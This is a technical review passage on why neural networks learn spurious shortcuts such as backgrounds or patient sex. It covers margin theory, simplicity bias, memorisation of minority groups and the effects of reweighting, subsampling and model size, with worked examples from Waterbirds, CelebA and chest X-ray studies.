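Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect *statistical skew* and tested for it in neural networks. They took 30,000 images of handwritten digits, to be classified as 0–4 or 5–9, and made two versions of each, one with an extra image channel that matched the label and one with a channel that did not. They then duplicated the matching versions until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The duplicates add no new images, so they would leave a max-margin classifier unchanged. But the network trained on the enlarged set lost more accuracy than one trained on the balanced set when the extra channel changed. An image network showed the same difference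 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with coloured lines as the attribute.

### Exceptions are cheap to fit

Real images, unlike the four points, vary in difficulty, which can lead even the max-margin classifier to use the attribute. In experiments with digits and photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues found that a classifier needs larger weights to fit more examples with a margin of 1. They suspect, but haven't proved, that this happens because larger samples contain more hard cases.

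Let N_all be the smallest norm that gives every training example a margin of at least 1 using core features alone, and let N_min be the smallest norm that does so for the conflicting examples. Suppose that N_all is 10 and N_min is 1. A weight of 1 on the attribute gives every aligned example a margin of at least 1, as long as the core features don't lower it. The attribute also lowers the margin of each conflicting example by 1, so the core features must contribute 2 on those examples, which requires core weights with a norm of 2. The total norm is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2. Using core features alone would require a norm of 10, so the max-margin classifier will also use the attribute.

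Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between the two norms *geometric skew*. They prove that, for an attribute that equals +1 or −1 and is independent of the core features within each class, the max-margin classifier's attribute weight v satisfies roughly

1 − 2√(N_min/N_all) ≤ v ≤ N_all/N_min − 1.

With a norm ratio of 0.1, v lies between 0.37 and 9. These limits are loose, and an intermediate step in the proof gives a tighter lower limit of 0.78 for the norms in the example. At that weight, putting the opposite background behind an aligned bird would lower its margin from 1 to −0.55, so the classifier would misclassify it. In the four-point dataset, fitting the conflicting examples alone takes as large a norm as fitting the whole set, so the ratio is 1 and the upper limit is 0.

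They also tested this on an obesity dataset with features such as height, weight and mode of transport. In the original data, using public transport had almost no relation to the label, and a max-margin classifier got every test case right. They then sampled a training set in which public transport matched the label for 581 people and conflicted with it for 10. The new classifier correctly labeled 99.5% of test cases where the attribute matched the label and 57.2% where it did not.

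### Large margins and uniform margins

Puli and colleagues argue that the preference for large margins itself causes the shortcut to persist. The logistic loss on an example with margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)), which keeps falling as m grows. Training can therefore lower the loss by further increasing the margins of easy examples, and it can reach a very low loss even if margins differ widely between groups.

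Puli and colleagues demonstrated this with a linear task in which each example consists of 300 numbers. One is the attribute multiplied by 10, another is the label itself (the core feature), and the other 298 are random noise. The attribute matches the label 90% of the time. Because of its larger scale, its contribution to the output at first grows 80 times as fast as that of the core feature (10² × (2 × 0.9 − 1)). They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples until it classified all of them correctly, with a loss of around 10⁻⁹. On new data, it correctly classified about 90% of examples where the attribute matched the label, but only about 30% of those where the two conflicted. The model had used the random noise to fit the conflicting training examples.

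Classifying most examples by the attribute and fitting the exceptions through their noise can take smaller weights than using the core feature. As a simplified case, suppose only 10 of the 1,000 examples conflict. A weight of 1 on the core feature gives every example a margin of 1, with a squared norm of 1. If we ignore chance overlaps between the noise in different examples, the combination of attribute, core feature and fitted noise with the smallest norm takes 0.87 of an aligned example's margin from the attribute and 0.13 from the core feature. Its squared norm is about 0.13. The overlaps increase the norm, but the example still shows how it can be smaller than with the core feature alone. On a new conflicting example, the two features together contribute −0.75 to the margin, and the fitted noise doesn't help. Nagarajan and colleagues call this geometric skew. Fitting the 10 exceptions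 alone takes a norm of only about 0.18, while fitting the full set takes about 1.

Puli and colleagues prove a general version. Let n be the number of examples, k the number that conflict, d the number of inputs and B the scale of the attribute. Suppose n is large enough, k is below n/10, d is at least a constant times k log(3n), and B exceeds a constant times √(d/k). Then the max-margin classifier almost certainly relies more on the attribute than on the core feature. Its accuracy on new conflicting examples is then at most 50%. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

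The theorem does not fully explain the experiment. With about 100 conflicting examples, k log(3n) is about 800, well above the 300 inputs, so the condition on d holds only if its unspecified constant is small. The theorem also describes the limit of training, but the experiment stopped after 50,000 passes through the data. The slow fading that Nagarajan and colleagues describe may explain part of the result.

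As a remedy, Puli and colleagues propose aiming for equal margins. They prove that a linear model in this task must use only the core feature if it has fewer weights than examples and gives every training example the same positive margin. A model that used the attribute would give aligned examples larger margins than conflicting ones, and the noise could not even out the difference on every example at once.

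To encourage equal margins, they use losses that start to rise again once a margin is large enough, and call the approach *margin control*. The simplest of these adds a penalty on the squared output f(x):

log(1 + e^(−m)) + λ f(x)².

With λ = 0.1, this loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.2. Another of their losses multiplies the margin by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows, 1 − σ(m/T), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and T sets the scale. The product peaks at 0.278T, when the margin is 1.278T. (The paper mistakenly gives 0.278T as the margin too.)

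The table shows worst-group accuracy for ERM and for the penalty on squared outputs. None of these methods used group annotations to train the weights, but for the first two rows Puli and colleagues used them to choose settings such as the learning rate.

| Method | Groups known when choosing settings | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Yes | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
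| Output penalty | Yes | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| ERM | No | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Output penalty | No | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

Each figure is the average of only two runs. The gain on CelebA is uncertain because the ERM runs there varied so much, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points in the first row. The gains on Waterbirds and CivilComments are well outside the spread between runs. Even with the penalty, the error in the worst group is between 19% and 32%, though some of those errors may be unrelated to shortcuts.

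ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. Puli and colleagues suggest that high values of both make training too unstable for margins to grow, which would have a similar effect to margin control. Their best ERM model on CelebA came from the 13th pass of a run with high values of both, when the loss was about 0.4 in both the shortcut group and the leftover group.

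*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also links large learning rates to less reliance on shortcuts, but its analysis suggests another mechanism. In an idealised network with separate parts for core and spurious features, aligned examples that the network classifies confidently contribute almost nothing to the next step, so the misclassified conflicting examples have most of the influence.

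Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that large margins are not the only cause. They analyse linear networks trained with squared error, which penalises outputs for overshooting the target and so already limits margins. Suppose that each group forms a cluster, that the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another at distance 1 from the origin, and that examples scatter around their centre with variance σ². A group with a share π of the data then gets a weight of size

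π/(σ² + π)

in the direction of its centre. Without scatter, the weight is 1 for every group, however small. With σ² = 1, a group with 47.5% of the data gets a weight of 0.32, and one with 2.5% gets 0.02.

This revises Puli and colleagues' account without contradicting their theorem. In their linear task, the core feature equals the label exactly, so least squares would put all the weight on it when there are more examples than inputs. Lim and colleagues assume scatter that also blurs the core features, so their case is closer to the noisy one. Lim and colleagues' result suggests that equal margins prevent reliance on the shortcut only to the extent that the model can extract the core feature without noise.

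### Simpler features

A common explanation for shortcuts is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns before complex ones. This explanation assumes the attribute is simpler than the core feature. That seems plausible for Waterbirds, where water has a recognisable colour and texture while birds come in many shapes and poses. It is less obvious for CelebA, where the core feature, hair colour, looks simpler than the attribute, gender.

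The explanation therefore needs a measure of simplicity that does not depend on human impressions. Lim and colleagues measure how closely a feature matches the patterns a network learns fastest, and call this its *availability*. In the image datasets they tested, the shortcut was more available than the core feature, even though it predicted the label less well. In CelebA, the patterns learned fastest involved the edges of the face and the background of the photograph rather than the hair.

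Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, use the strength of a feature, the length of the vector that represents it in the input. They build on an earlier proof, by Hu and colleagues (2020), that a wide network with one hidden layer behaves almost like a linear model early in training. From this they derive how fast each feature's contribution to the output grows. If the two classes are equally common and the attribute matches the label with probability p, the attribute's contribution grows faster than the core feature's when

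(2p − 1) × (attribute strength)² > (core strength)².

The factor 2p − 1 also governs the first step in the four-point dataset. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive essentially the same condition from a different model of the data. Under this condition, the attribute's squared strength must be only 1.11 times that of the core feature at a match rate of 95%. At 60% it must be five times as large, and at 50% no strength is enough.

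According to Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, whether the shortcut lasts depends not only on its head start but also, in a later phase, on each feature's noise-to-signal ratio, which is its variation divided by its strength. If this ratio is 0.1 for the attribute and 1 for the core feature, the core feature contributes at most about 0.14 to the output on aligned examples, where the target is 1 or −1. But this phase is still early in training, and the proof assumes that the share of conflicting examples approaches zero as the dataset grows.

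Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes only the start of training and doesn't explain why a network does not learn the better feature later. They also point out that both features in their task are linear, so a preference for linear patterns can't explain why a network would favor one over the other. This second objection depends on the definition of simplicity. If simplicity means strength, the attribute is much simpler, because they multiplied it by 10. Their theorem also requires a large enough scale, so the two explanations share an assumption.

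A network that learns a shortcut first can keep relying on it. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study a task in which the label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign. No linear classifier can compute this rule, but a third input matches the label most of the time. They analyse a network with one hidden layer trained by *stochastic gradient descent*, which computes each step from a random batch of examples. The network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. The examples where the shortcut matches the label then have such large margins that they contribute little to further learning, and the core rule remains suppressed.

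LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones. This happens with about the amount of data that would be enough to learn the core rule if there were no shortcut. But the proof requires the share of conflicting examples to shrink towards zero. When the share stays fixed, they find preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core rule but also keeps the shortcut in a separate set of neurons.

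The amount of data also matters in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026), which treats learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. This description includes the prediction rule and the information needed to correct its mistakes. Suppose a core rule makes no mistakes but takes 10,000 bits more to describe than the shortcut. If the shortcut is right 95% of the time, correcting it takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the core rule gives the shorter description once there are more than about 35,000 examples. If the shortcut is right 99% of the time, the threshold rises to about 124,000.

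On a partly synthetic benchmark, Kasetty and colleagues found that neural networks moved between features in the order this theory predicts. More data can therefore make a model abandon a simple shortcut, even if the sampling bias stays the same. They also identified the reverse case, in which a larger dataset justifies learning a complex but unreliable cue that a smaller one would not.

Theorists disagree about whether random batches help networks favour core features over shortcuts. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) assumes that networks contain specialised parts for different features, and treats training as a contest between those parts. It concludes that computing each step from the full dataset favours shortcuts in the long run, while small random batches favour core features. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that random batches do not guarantee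 that core features win within a finite run, but their proof uses large batches, which make the steps less random.

### Sampling and the learning rule

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*, Puli and colleagues argue that the learning rule is to blame for the shortcut, because a different rule can avoid it on the same biased data. In their linear task, a rule that produces equal margins does so. The result from *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* is consistent with this argument, since least squares ignores spurious features on average but starts to rely on them when a penalty on the weights is added.

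But better sampling can also remove the shortcut without changing the learning rule. At p = 0.5, no training step on the four-point dataset gives the attribute any weight, and the condition for learning the attribute faster than the core feature can't hold. Geometric skew mostly disappears too, because half of the examples conflict with the attribute, and fitting them takes nearly as large a norm as fitting the whole set.

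In these models, biased sampling and the learning rule together produce the shortcut, and correcting either one can be enough. Puli and colleagues are right that the shift between training and test data does not make the shortcut unavoidable. Unlike in the noisy case, the same predictor is best for every mixture of groups, so a learning rule that finds it loses no accuracy on the biased population.

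Real datasets and networks match this account less closely. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that some comments in CivilComments have ambiguous labels, so there may be no core feature that determines every label. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues, even the network trained on the balanced set was not fully robust to changes in the coloured lines, and they suspect other causes specific to how neural networks learn. That dataset also had only 5,000 distinct photographs, each repeated with ten different line patterns.

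A dataset can also look balanced when it is not. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted photographs of cats and dogs at random, making 99.9% bluish and 0.1% greenish, so colour had no relation to the label. When they tested an image network on greenish photographs only, its accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points. They attribute the drop to the difference between the blue and green channels, which is a copy of the picture in a bluish photograph and a negative of it in a greenish one. A model that uses this difference can classify bluish photographs correctly and still misclassify greenish ones. The training data therefore contained a spurious correlation, but a table of labels and colours would not have shown it. The drop shrank when they raised the share of greenish photographs to 10%.

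## How large models memorise the minority examples

A network that relies on a shortcut can still classify every training example correctly, including those where the shortcut fails. The ERM networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained in 2019 correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group. But on new examples, their worst-group accuracy was 60.0% on Waterbirds, 41.1% on CelebA and 65.7% on MultiNLI, where average accuracy was 82.5%.

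The networks had therefore fitted many minority examples in ways that did not carry over to new ones. This is *memorisation*, which means fitting a training example using details peculiar to it, such as the exact pattern of leaves behind one gull. An *overparameterised* model, one large enough to fit every training example exactly, can always fall back on such details.

Under ERM, making memorisation harder does not help the minority. Sagawa and colleagues trained image networks with a penalty on squared weights 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength, so that the networks could no longer fit every training example.

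| Dataset | Penalty | Average accuracy, new examples | Worst group, training examples | Worst group, new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Usual | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| Waterbirds | Strong | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| CelebA | Usual | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong | 95.8% | 40.4% | 37.8% |

The strong penalty narrowed the gap between training and new examples, but mainly because accuracy on the rare training examples fell sharply. Misclassifying them adds little to the average loss. On Waterbirds, the network that fitted all the training examples did much better on new minority examples than the penalised one, so it must have learned something general from the minority as well as memorising it. On CelebA, the difference of 3.3 points is within the sampling error for 180 test photographs of blond men.

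### Model size and reweighted training

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues tested how model size affects performance on the worst group. They used *reweighting*, which multiplies each example's loss by 1/p, where p is its group's share of the training data, so that every group counts equally. For CelebA, they trained a ten-layer image network and varied its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed each image through a fixed, pre-trained network, computed between 1 and 10,000 random features from the output, and fitted a logistic regression to those features. They also used their synthetic data with 100 noisy core features and 100 clearer spurious ones, this time with 3,000 training examples.

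| Dataset | Worst-group error, best small model | Worst-group error, large models | Worst-group error without reweighting, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% | over 50% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% or more | about 44% |
| Synthetic | 28.5% | about 55% | over 48% |

The best small model was the narrowest network on CelebA and a model with 90 random features on Waterbirds. Neither could fit all its training data, and their worst-group training errors were 12.4% and 17.7%, respectively. The large models made no training errors. They had a lower average error on new examples than the small models, but they did worst on the smallest groups, which were blond men in CelebA and waterbirds on land in Waterbirds.

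Under plain ERM, which doesn't reweight the examples, the worst group did badly at every model size. Reweighting helped the small models a great deal, but most of this benefit disappeared as the models grew. The experiments therefore don't show that a larger model makes plain ERM worse.

Sagawa and colleagues used the synthetic data to check what caused larger models to have higher worst-group error. When they replaced the spurious features with noise centred on zero, or made the four groups equally large, a large model had the lowest worst-group error. Increasing model size also did not raise this error when the spurious features were noisier than the core features. It did so only when aligned examples were common and the spurious features were no noisier than the core features.

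### The cost of memorising an example

To explain these results, Sagawa and colleagues analysed a linear model in which memorisation can be defined exactly. The label y and the attribute a are each +1 or −1. Each example has one core feature with mean y and variance σ²core, one spurious feature with mean a and variance σ²spu, and N noise features whose squares add up to about σ²noise. In the minority examples, the attribute conflicts with the label (a = −y).

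When N is very large, the noise-feature vectors of any two examples are nearly orthogonal. Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the model's weights therefore changes the output on that example and hardly affects any other. Raising an example's margin by s this way means adding s/σ²noise times its noise vector, which adds s²/σ²noise to the squared norm of the weights.

With enough noise features, the model can separate the training data perfectly, so gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier. Reweighting doesn't change this, because every example must have a margin of at least 1, however much its loss counts. The model therefore relies on whichever features let it meet that condition with the smallest weights.

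Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, and the attribute conflicts with the label in 50 of them. Let σ²core and σ²noise both be 1, and let the spurious feature equal the attribute exactly. A model that uses only the attribute, with a weight of 1, gives each of the 950 aligned examples a margin of 1 without memorising anything. Each conflicting example starts with a margin of −1, and raising it to 1 by memorisation adds 2² = 4 to the squared norm. The total squared norm is 1 + 50 × 4 = 201.

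A model that uses only the core feature is affected by noise in every group. For 16% of examples, the noise pushes the core feature to the wrong side of zero, so increasing its weight makes their margins worse. Many others are on the right side but too close to zero to have a margin of 1. The squared norm is smallest when the weight is about 0.67, and the model then still needs some memorisation for 69% of the examples. That smallest squared norm is about 463, more than twice that of the attribute-only model.

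If 150 of the examples conflicted, the order would reverse. Any attribute-only model would need a squared norm of at least about 510, while the core-only model would still need 463. A larger minority increases the norm the shortcut requires because each exception adds to it.

### The theorem

Sagawa and colleagues prove a bound for each strategy. Write n for the number of training examples, n_min for the number that conflict and n_maj for the number that are aligned. If the attribute is clear enough, some model that ignores the core feature fits all the data with

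squared norm ≤ C₁ + C₂ n_min / σ²noise,

while every model that ignores the attribute and fits all the data has

squared norm ≥ C₃ n / σ²noise.

C₁, C₂ and C₃ are positive constants, with C₃ depending on σ²core. The weight norm needed to fit the training data grows with the number of exceptions if the model uses the attribute, and with the size of the whole dataset if it uses a noisy core feature.

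The max-margin classifier can combine both features, so comparing these two extremes is not enough. The main theorem covers every combination, under these conditions:

- at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples are aligned, and at least 100 conflict;
- σ²core is at least 1;
- σ²spu is at most 1 / (16 ln(100 n_maj));
- σ²noise is at most n_maj / 600²;
- N is large enough.

With high probability, the max-margin classifier then has an error of at least 2/3 in its worst group, which is worse than guessing.

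The smallest dataset that satisfies these conditions has 100 conflicting and 200,000 aligned examples. The variance of the spurious feature can then be at most about 0.0037. With σ²core = 1 and σ²noise = 0.5, the constants in the proof give a squared norm of at most about 1,365 for the attribute-only model and at least about 50,700 for any core-only model.

The proof derives the error from these norms in two steps. The max-margin classifier has the smallest norm of all, so its norm is no larger than that of the attribute-only model. With a norm this small, it can memorise at most one in 200 aligned examples to any substantial degree. The core and spurious features alone must therefore classify almost all the aligned examples correctly.

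For this to happen, the two features' combined average contribution must be at least 2.5 times the standard deviation of their combined noise. With σ²core = 1, the core feature can supply at most 1 of that 2.5, so the attribute must supply at least 1.5. On a new conflicting example, the attribute counts against the label, so the total is at most 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. A Gaussian variable with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1 is negative about 69% of the time. Small correction terms in the proof reduce the guaranteed error to 2/3.

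Reweighting works for a model without noise features, which cannot memorise training examples. In Sagawa and colleagues' comparison, the minority is still one example in 2,001, σ²core is 1 and the attribute feature has no noise. Reweighting makes the attribute independent of the label, so with unlimited data the best model puts a weight of 2 on the core feature and 0 on the attribute. Their theorem guarantees a worst-group error below 1/4 once the dataset is large enough.

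### What the linear model leaves out

The theorem applies only when the minority is at most 0.05% of the data, while conflicting examples make up 5% of Waterbirds. It describes the end point of unlimited training and gives no practical figure for how many noise features are enough. But the simulations show the same pattern with a 10% minority and ordinary training, so these conditions are probably stricter than necessary.

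A more important limitation is that the linear model's core and spurious features are fixed in advance, so adding noise features only gives it more room to memorise. A deep network learns its own features, and a larger one may learn to recognise birds better and so have fewer examples to memorise. Its weights also affect many examples at once. The fully trained Waterbirds network improved on new minority images when it fitted those in the training set, which can't happen through memorisation in the linear model.

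The theorem also assumes that the core feature is noisier than the attribute, which Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge need not be true. An accurate rule based on core features may exist but require larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues call this situation geometric skew. The theorem does not show which explanation applies to a dataset like CelebA, where the hair is usually clearly visible.

### Looking for memorised examples in neural networks

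If networks memorise the minority examples, it may be possible to find where. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that matter only for those examples. They trained an image network, ResNet-50, on Waterbirds by ERM and treated each channel, a set of weights that detects one pattern across the image, as a neuron. They then set one to three neurons to zero, choosing those with the largest weights or those whose weights had the largest effect on a group's loss.

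Training accuracy changed by at most 11.96 percentage points for the minority groups and 2.15 for the majority groups. Replacing the selected weights with small random values had similar effects, and adding a little noise to them had smaller effects. In CelebA, zeroing a single neuron changed training accuracy by 10.2 points for the minority group and by 0.3 to 4.9 points for the other groups.

This could simply mean that minority examples lie close to the decision boundary, where a small disturbance can change the prediction. If so, new minority images should be about as sensitive as the minority training images. You et al. compared the two after zeroing the neurons with the largest weights in a model trained on Waterbirds. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

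| Neurons zeroed | Landbirds on water, training | Landbirds on water, new | Waterbirds on land, training | Waterbirds on land, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.90 | 0.89 | 3.57 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.07 | 2.48 | 7.15 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.63 | 2.17 | 10.72 | 0.31 |

For waterbirds on land, the training images were much more sensitive, as expected if the model had memorised them. But a change of 10.72 points is only six of the 56 training images. For landbirds on water, the difference was small with two neurons and reversed with three.

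The network had also not fully fitted the minority groups. Its training accuracy was 47.8% on landbirds on water and 69.6% on waterbirds on land, compared with 35.7% and 57.0% on new images. You and colleagues therefore studied a network that had memorised much less than the ones Sagawa and colleagues trained to near-perfect accuracy. The experiment supports the idea that a few neurons play an outsized role for some minority examples, but it does not show where memorisation happens in a fully fitted network.

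You and colleagues also tested whether a network improves when it relies less on such neurons. They made a copy of the network without the top-ranked 0.01% of neurons, then fine-tuned the original to match its internal features to the copy's. Over ten runs, worst-group accuracy rose from 64.0% to 80.9% on Waterbirds when they chose neurons by weight, and from 47.0% to 57.8% on CelebA when they chose them by effect on the loss. But the fine-tuning also replaced the usual classification loss with squared error. With the classification loss, the gain on Waterbirds was 7.3 points instead of 16.9, so the treatment of the neurons cannot account for the whole 16.9-point gain.

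Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, blurred each training image shown to a network fully trained on Waterbirds and recorded whether the predicted label changed. If the network has fitted an image through details peculiar to that image, removing fine detail should change the prediction. The prediction changed for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water.

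The difference is large, although it comes from one dataset and one training run. It is weaker evidence of memorisation than it looks, because blurring removes the details of the bird but leaves the colour of the background. A network that recognised a landbird by its beak could switch to "waterbird" once only the blue of the water was recognisable. The same network classified 77.8% of new landbirds on water correctly, so it is unlikely to have memorised as many as 70% of those in its training set.

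### How the groups differ during training

Fazla and Hashemi study the period before a network fits the minority. They prove that if the shortcut is strong and common enough for the network to learn it faster than the core feature, there is an early period when every aligned example has an expected loss below ln 2 and every conflicting example has one above it. A model that gives both labels a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, so during this period the network does worse than guessing on the minority. The proof applies to very wide networks that behave almost like linear models, and it does not establish how long the period lasts.

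An example's average loss during training is one estimate of how much a network has memorised it, since examples that take long to fit tend to need memorising. When the background is a strong shortcut for the label, this score mostly reflects the background. An ordinary landbird on water gets a high score, while a landbird in an unusual pose gets a low one if it stands in a forest.

Fazla and Hashemi compute two scores for each image, one for how hard the background makes it to classify and one for how hard the bird is to recognise. They first train a network that gives more weight to the examples it already fits well, which strengthens its reliance on the background as a shortcut. This network's average loss on an image is the background score. They then freeze it and train a second network on what it leaves unexplained, by adding the logarithm of the frozen network's predicted probabilities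 to the second network's output. The second network's average loss is the bird score. On the 100 images with the hardest birds, the bird score closely matched the score from a network trained on birds without backgrounds, with a cosine similarity of 0.918, where 1 means that the two sets of scores are proportional.

They used the scores to choose a tenth of the training data, without needing group annotations. They first took images with misleading backgrounds, then filled the remaining places with images whose backgrounds matched the bird, according to how hard the bird was to recognise. A standard network trained on the selected images reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 81.2% for a network trained on all the data with balanced classes. On a dataset of coloured digits, the figures were 83.4% and 56.6%. Training on a random tenth gave 62.2% on Waterbirds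 and 1.8% on the digits.

Choosing the images with the highest scores on EL2N, a common measure of difficulty based on prediction errors, worked fairly well on Waterbirds, at 88.1%, but gave 28.5% on UrbanCars-B, compared with 84.3% for the two-score method. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% with all the data to 92.8% with the two-score selection. These results fit the theory that the balance between aligned and conflicting examples determines what a network memorises, but a better balance would help under most other explanations of shortcuts too.

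### Whether larger models are worse in general

In later experiments, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that larger models were never clearly worse on the worst group. For *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, they trained image and language models by plain ERM until the models fitted the training data almost perfectly. They varied depth and width, and started from either random or pre-trained weights.

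Larger pre-trained models did steadily better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. Going from an 18-layer to a 152-layer network reduced worst-group error on Waterbirds by about 18%. Size made little difference on CelebA, and models trained from random weights did not improve with size on any of the datasets.

These findings are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who also found that increasing model size did no harm without reweighting. But the improvement in pre-trained models goes beyond what the linear theory allows. Pham and colleagues suggest that pre-training may be the reason. If a larger pre-trained network starts with better features for recognising birds, it has fewer examples to memorise.

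Even with reweighting, the harm depends on how freely a model can fit its training data. Sagawa and colleagues found that a strong penalty on squared weights reduced the worst-group error of large reweighted models but also lowered their average accuracy. With a strong enough penalty, larger models did better than smaller ones on Waterbirds and the synthetic data. On CelebA, a small network still did best at the one strong penalty they tried.

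According to *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024), the model size at which minority error peaks depends on the ratio of features to training examples, and some differences between groups can remain however large the model becomes.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that larger pre-trained models generally had better worst-group accuracy, but only with a suitable method of balancing the classes. Two common methods are to show examples of the rarer class more often and to give them more weight in the loss. With either method, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments rose at first but collapsed during long training runs, ending no higher than without balancing.

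LaBonte and colleagues believe that the networks overfitted the minority group within the rarer class. CelebA has 5.7 times as many photographs of non-blond people as of blond people, so balancing the classes makes each of the 1,387 photographs of blond men appear 5.7 times as often as a photograph of a non-blond person. LaBonte and colleagues trained for about three times the usual number of steps for CelebA, and stopping at the right moment appeared to prevent the collapse. For a pre-trained network of fixed size, the length of training can therefore matter as much as the number of weights does in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

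## What happens when the group proportions are changed

If skewed sampling leads a model to a shortcut, training the same model on a less skewed sample should weaken the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on synthetic data, where they controlled the size of every group. They kept the total at 3,000 training examples, weighted the groups equally in the loss, and varied the share of examples whose attribute matched the label. The larger that share, the more increasing the model's size hurt performance on the worst group. When the share was one half, the effect reversed, and large models did better on the worst group than any small model.

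A larger majority share also raised the worst-group error of small models, which can't memorise their training data. Making the attribute easier to read hardly affected these models. Skewed proportions therefore do some harm even without memorisation, probably because a reweighted loss is noisy when it depends on few conflicting examples.

### Raising the share of mismatched pairs

In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on real images. They trained networks on 10,000 chest X-rays to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), with the patient's sex as the attribute. In the most skewed training set, almost all the women had an effusion and almost all the men did not. Only 25 X-rays showed women without an effusion, and 25 showed men with one. In the other training sets, each of these two groups had between 500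 and 2,000 X-rays, increasing in steps, so that together they made up 10% to 40% of the data. The odds ratio between effusion and sex fell from about 40,000 in the most skewed set to 81 at 10% and 2.25 at 40%.

With 25 X-rays per conflicting group, worst-group accuracy was 26% for one network design and 35% for another. It rose as the conflicting groups' share of the X-rays grew. At every share, half the X-rays showed an effusion and half came from women, so the improvement can't come from making a rare label or attribute value more common. But the number of X-rays in the conflicting groups grew along with their share, so either or both could explain the improvement.

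The same procedure gave the same pattern for hair colour and gender in CelebA. However, its last two steps can't have gone as planned, because they required 1,500 and 2,000 blond men and only 1,374 were available for training.

Achara and colleagues also checked whether the networks relied less on sex. They ranked the regions of the image by their influence on the diagnosis, and compared this ranking with that of a network trained to recognise sex. They adjusted both rankings for that of a network trained on balanced data, to remove the similarity that even a good diagnosis would have to recognising sex. The remaining correlation was about 0.9 for the most skewed X-ray data with one of the designs, and it fell towards zero as they added mismatched pairs. The method itself causes some of this fall, because a network trained on nearly balanced data will resemble the balanced network used for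 the adjustment.

Balancing the training data left information about sex in the networks and mainly reduced its influence on the diagnosis. A simple classifier using one X-ray network's internal features could identify the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.92 after the most skewed training and 0.91 after balanced training.

An earlier study of brain scans, *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues, 2025), gives weaker evidence in the same direction. Making some combinations of sex and Alzheimer's diagnosis rare in the training data generally lowered diagnostic accuracy for those combinations. The effect was smaller for race, but the data included too few Black patients to create an equally strong skew.

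### Discarding the common examples

The simplest way to equalise the groups in a finished dataset is *subsampling*, which randomly discards examples from the larger groups until each matches the smallest. For CelebA, this leaves 1,387 photographs per group, which together make up 3.4% of the training data. For Waterbirds, it leaves 56 images per group, or 224 in total, which Sagawa and colleagues report as 4.6% of the training data.

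Despite this loss of data, subsampling worked well for large models. On CelebA, a large network trained on the subsample had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with reweighting. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. If blond men were the worst group for both networks, each worst-group figure has a standard error of about three points, so the difference is probably real. With subsampling, larger models had lower average and worst-group error than smaller ones, whereas with reweighting their worst-group error had been higher.

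The change in group proportions lowers average accuracy. The ERM network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on all of CelebA in 2019 had an average error of only 5.2%, though that network was different and deeper.

### Why reweighting makes no difference in the limit

Subsampling and reweighting both give every group the same total influence on the loss, but their results differ a lot. This is because a model that can separate its training data keeps increasing its margins, and the effect of a fixed weight then fades.

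Write the model's weights as a scale s times a fixed direction, so that example i has a margin of s mᵢ. With the exponential loss, multiplying the example's loss by qᵢ gives

qᵢ e^(−s mᵢ) = e^(−(s mᵢ − ln qᵢ)).

Reweighting is therefore equivalent to subtracting ln qᵢ from the margin. In CelebA, each blond man counts about 52 times as much as each non-blond woman, which lowers his margin by ln 52 ≈ 3.9 relative to hers. This difference matters when margins are around 5 but has little effect when they are around 1,000. As s grows, the example with the smallest mᵢ dominates the loss whatever its weight, so training approaches the same max-margin classifier as plain ERM. Training also approaches this classifier if the rare photographs are shown more often, because copies of an example add no new constraints.

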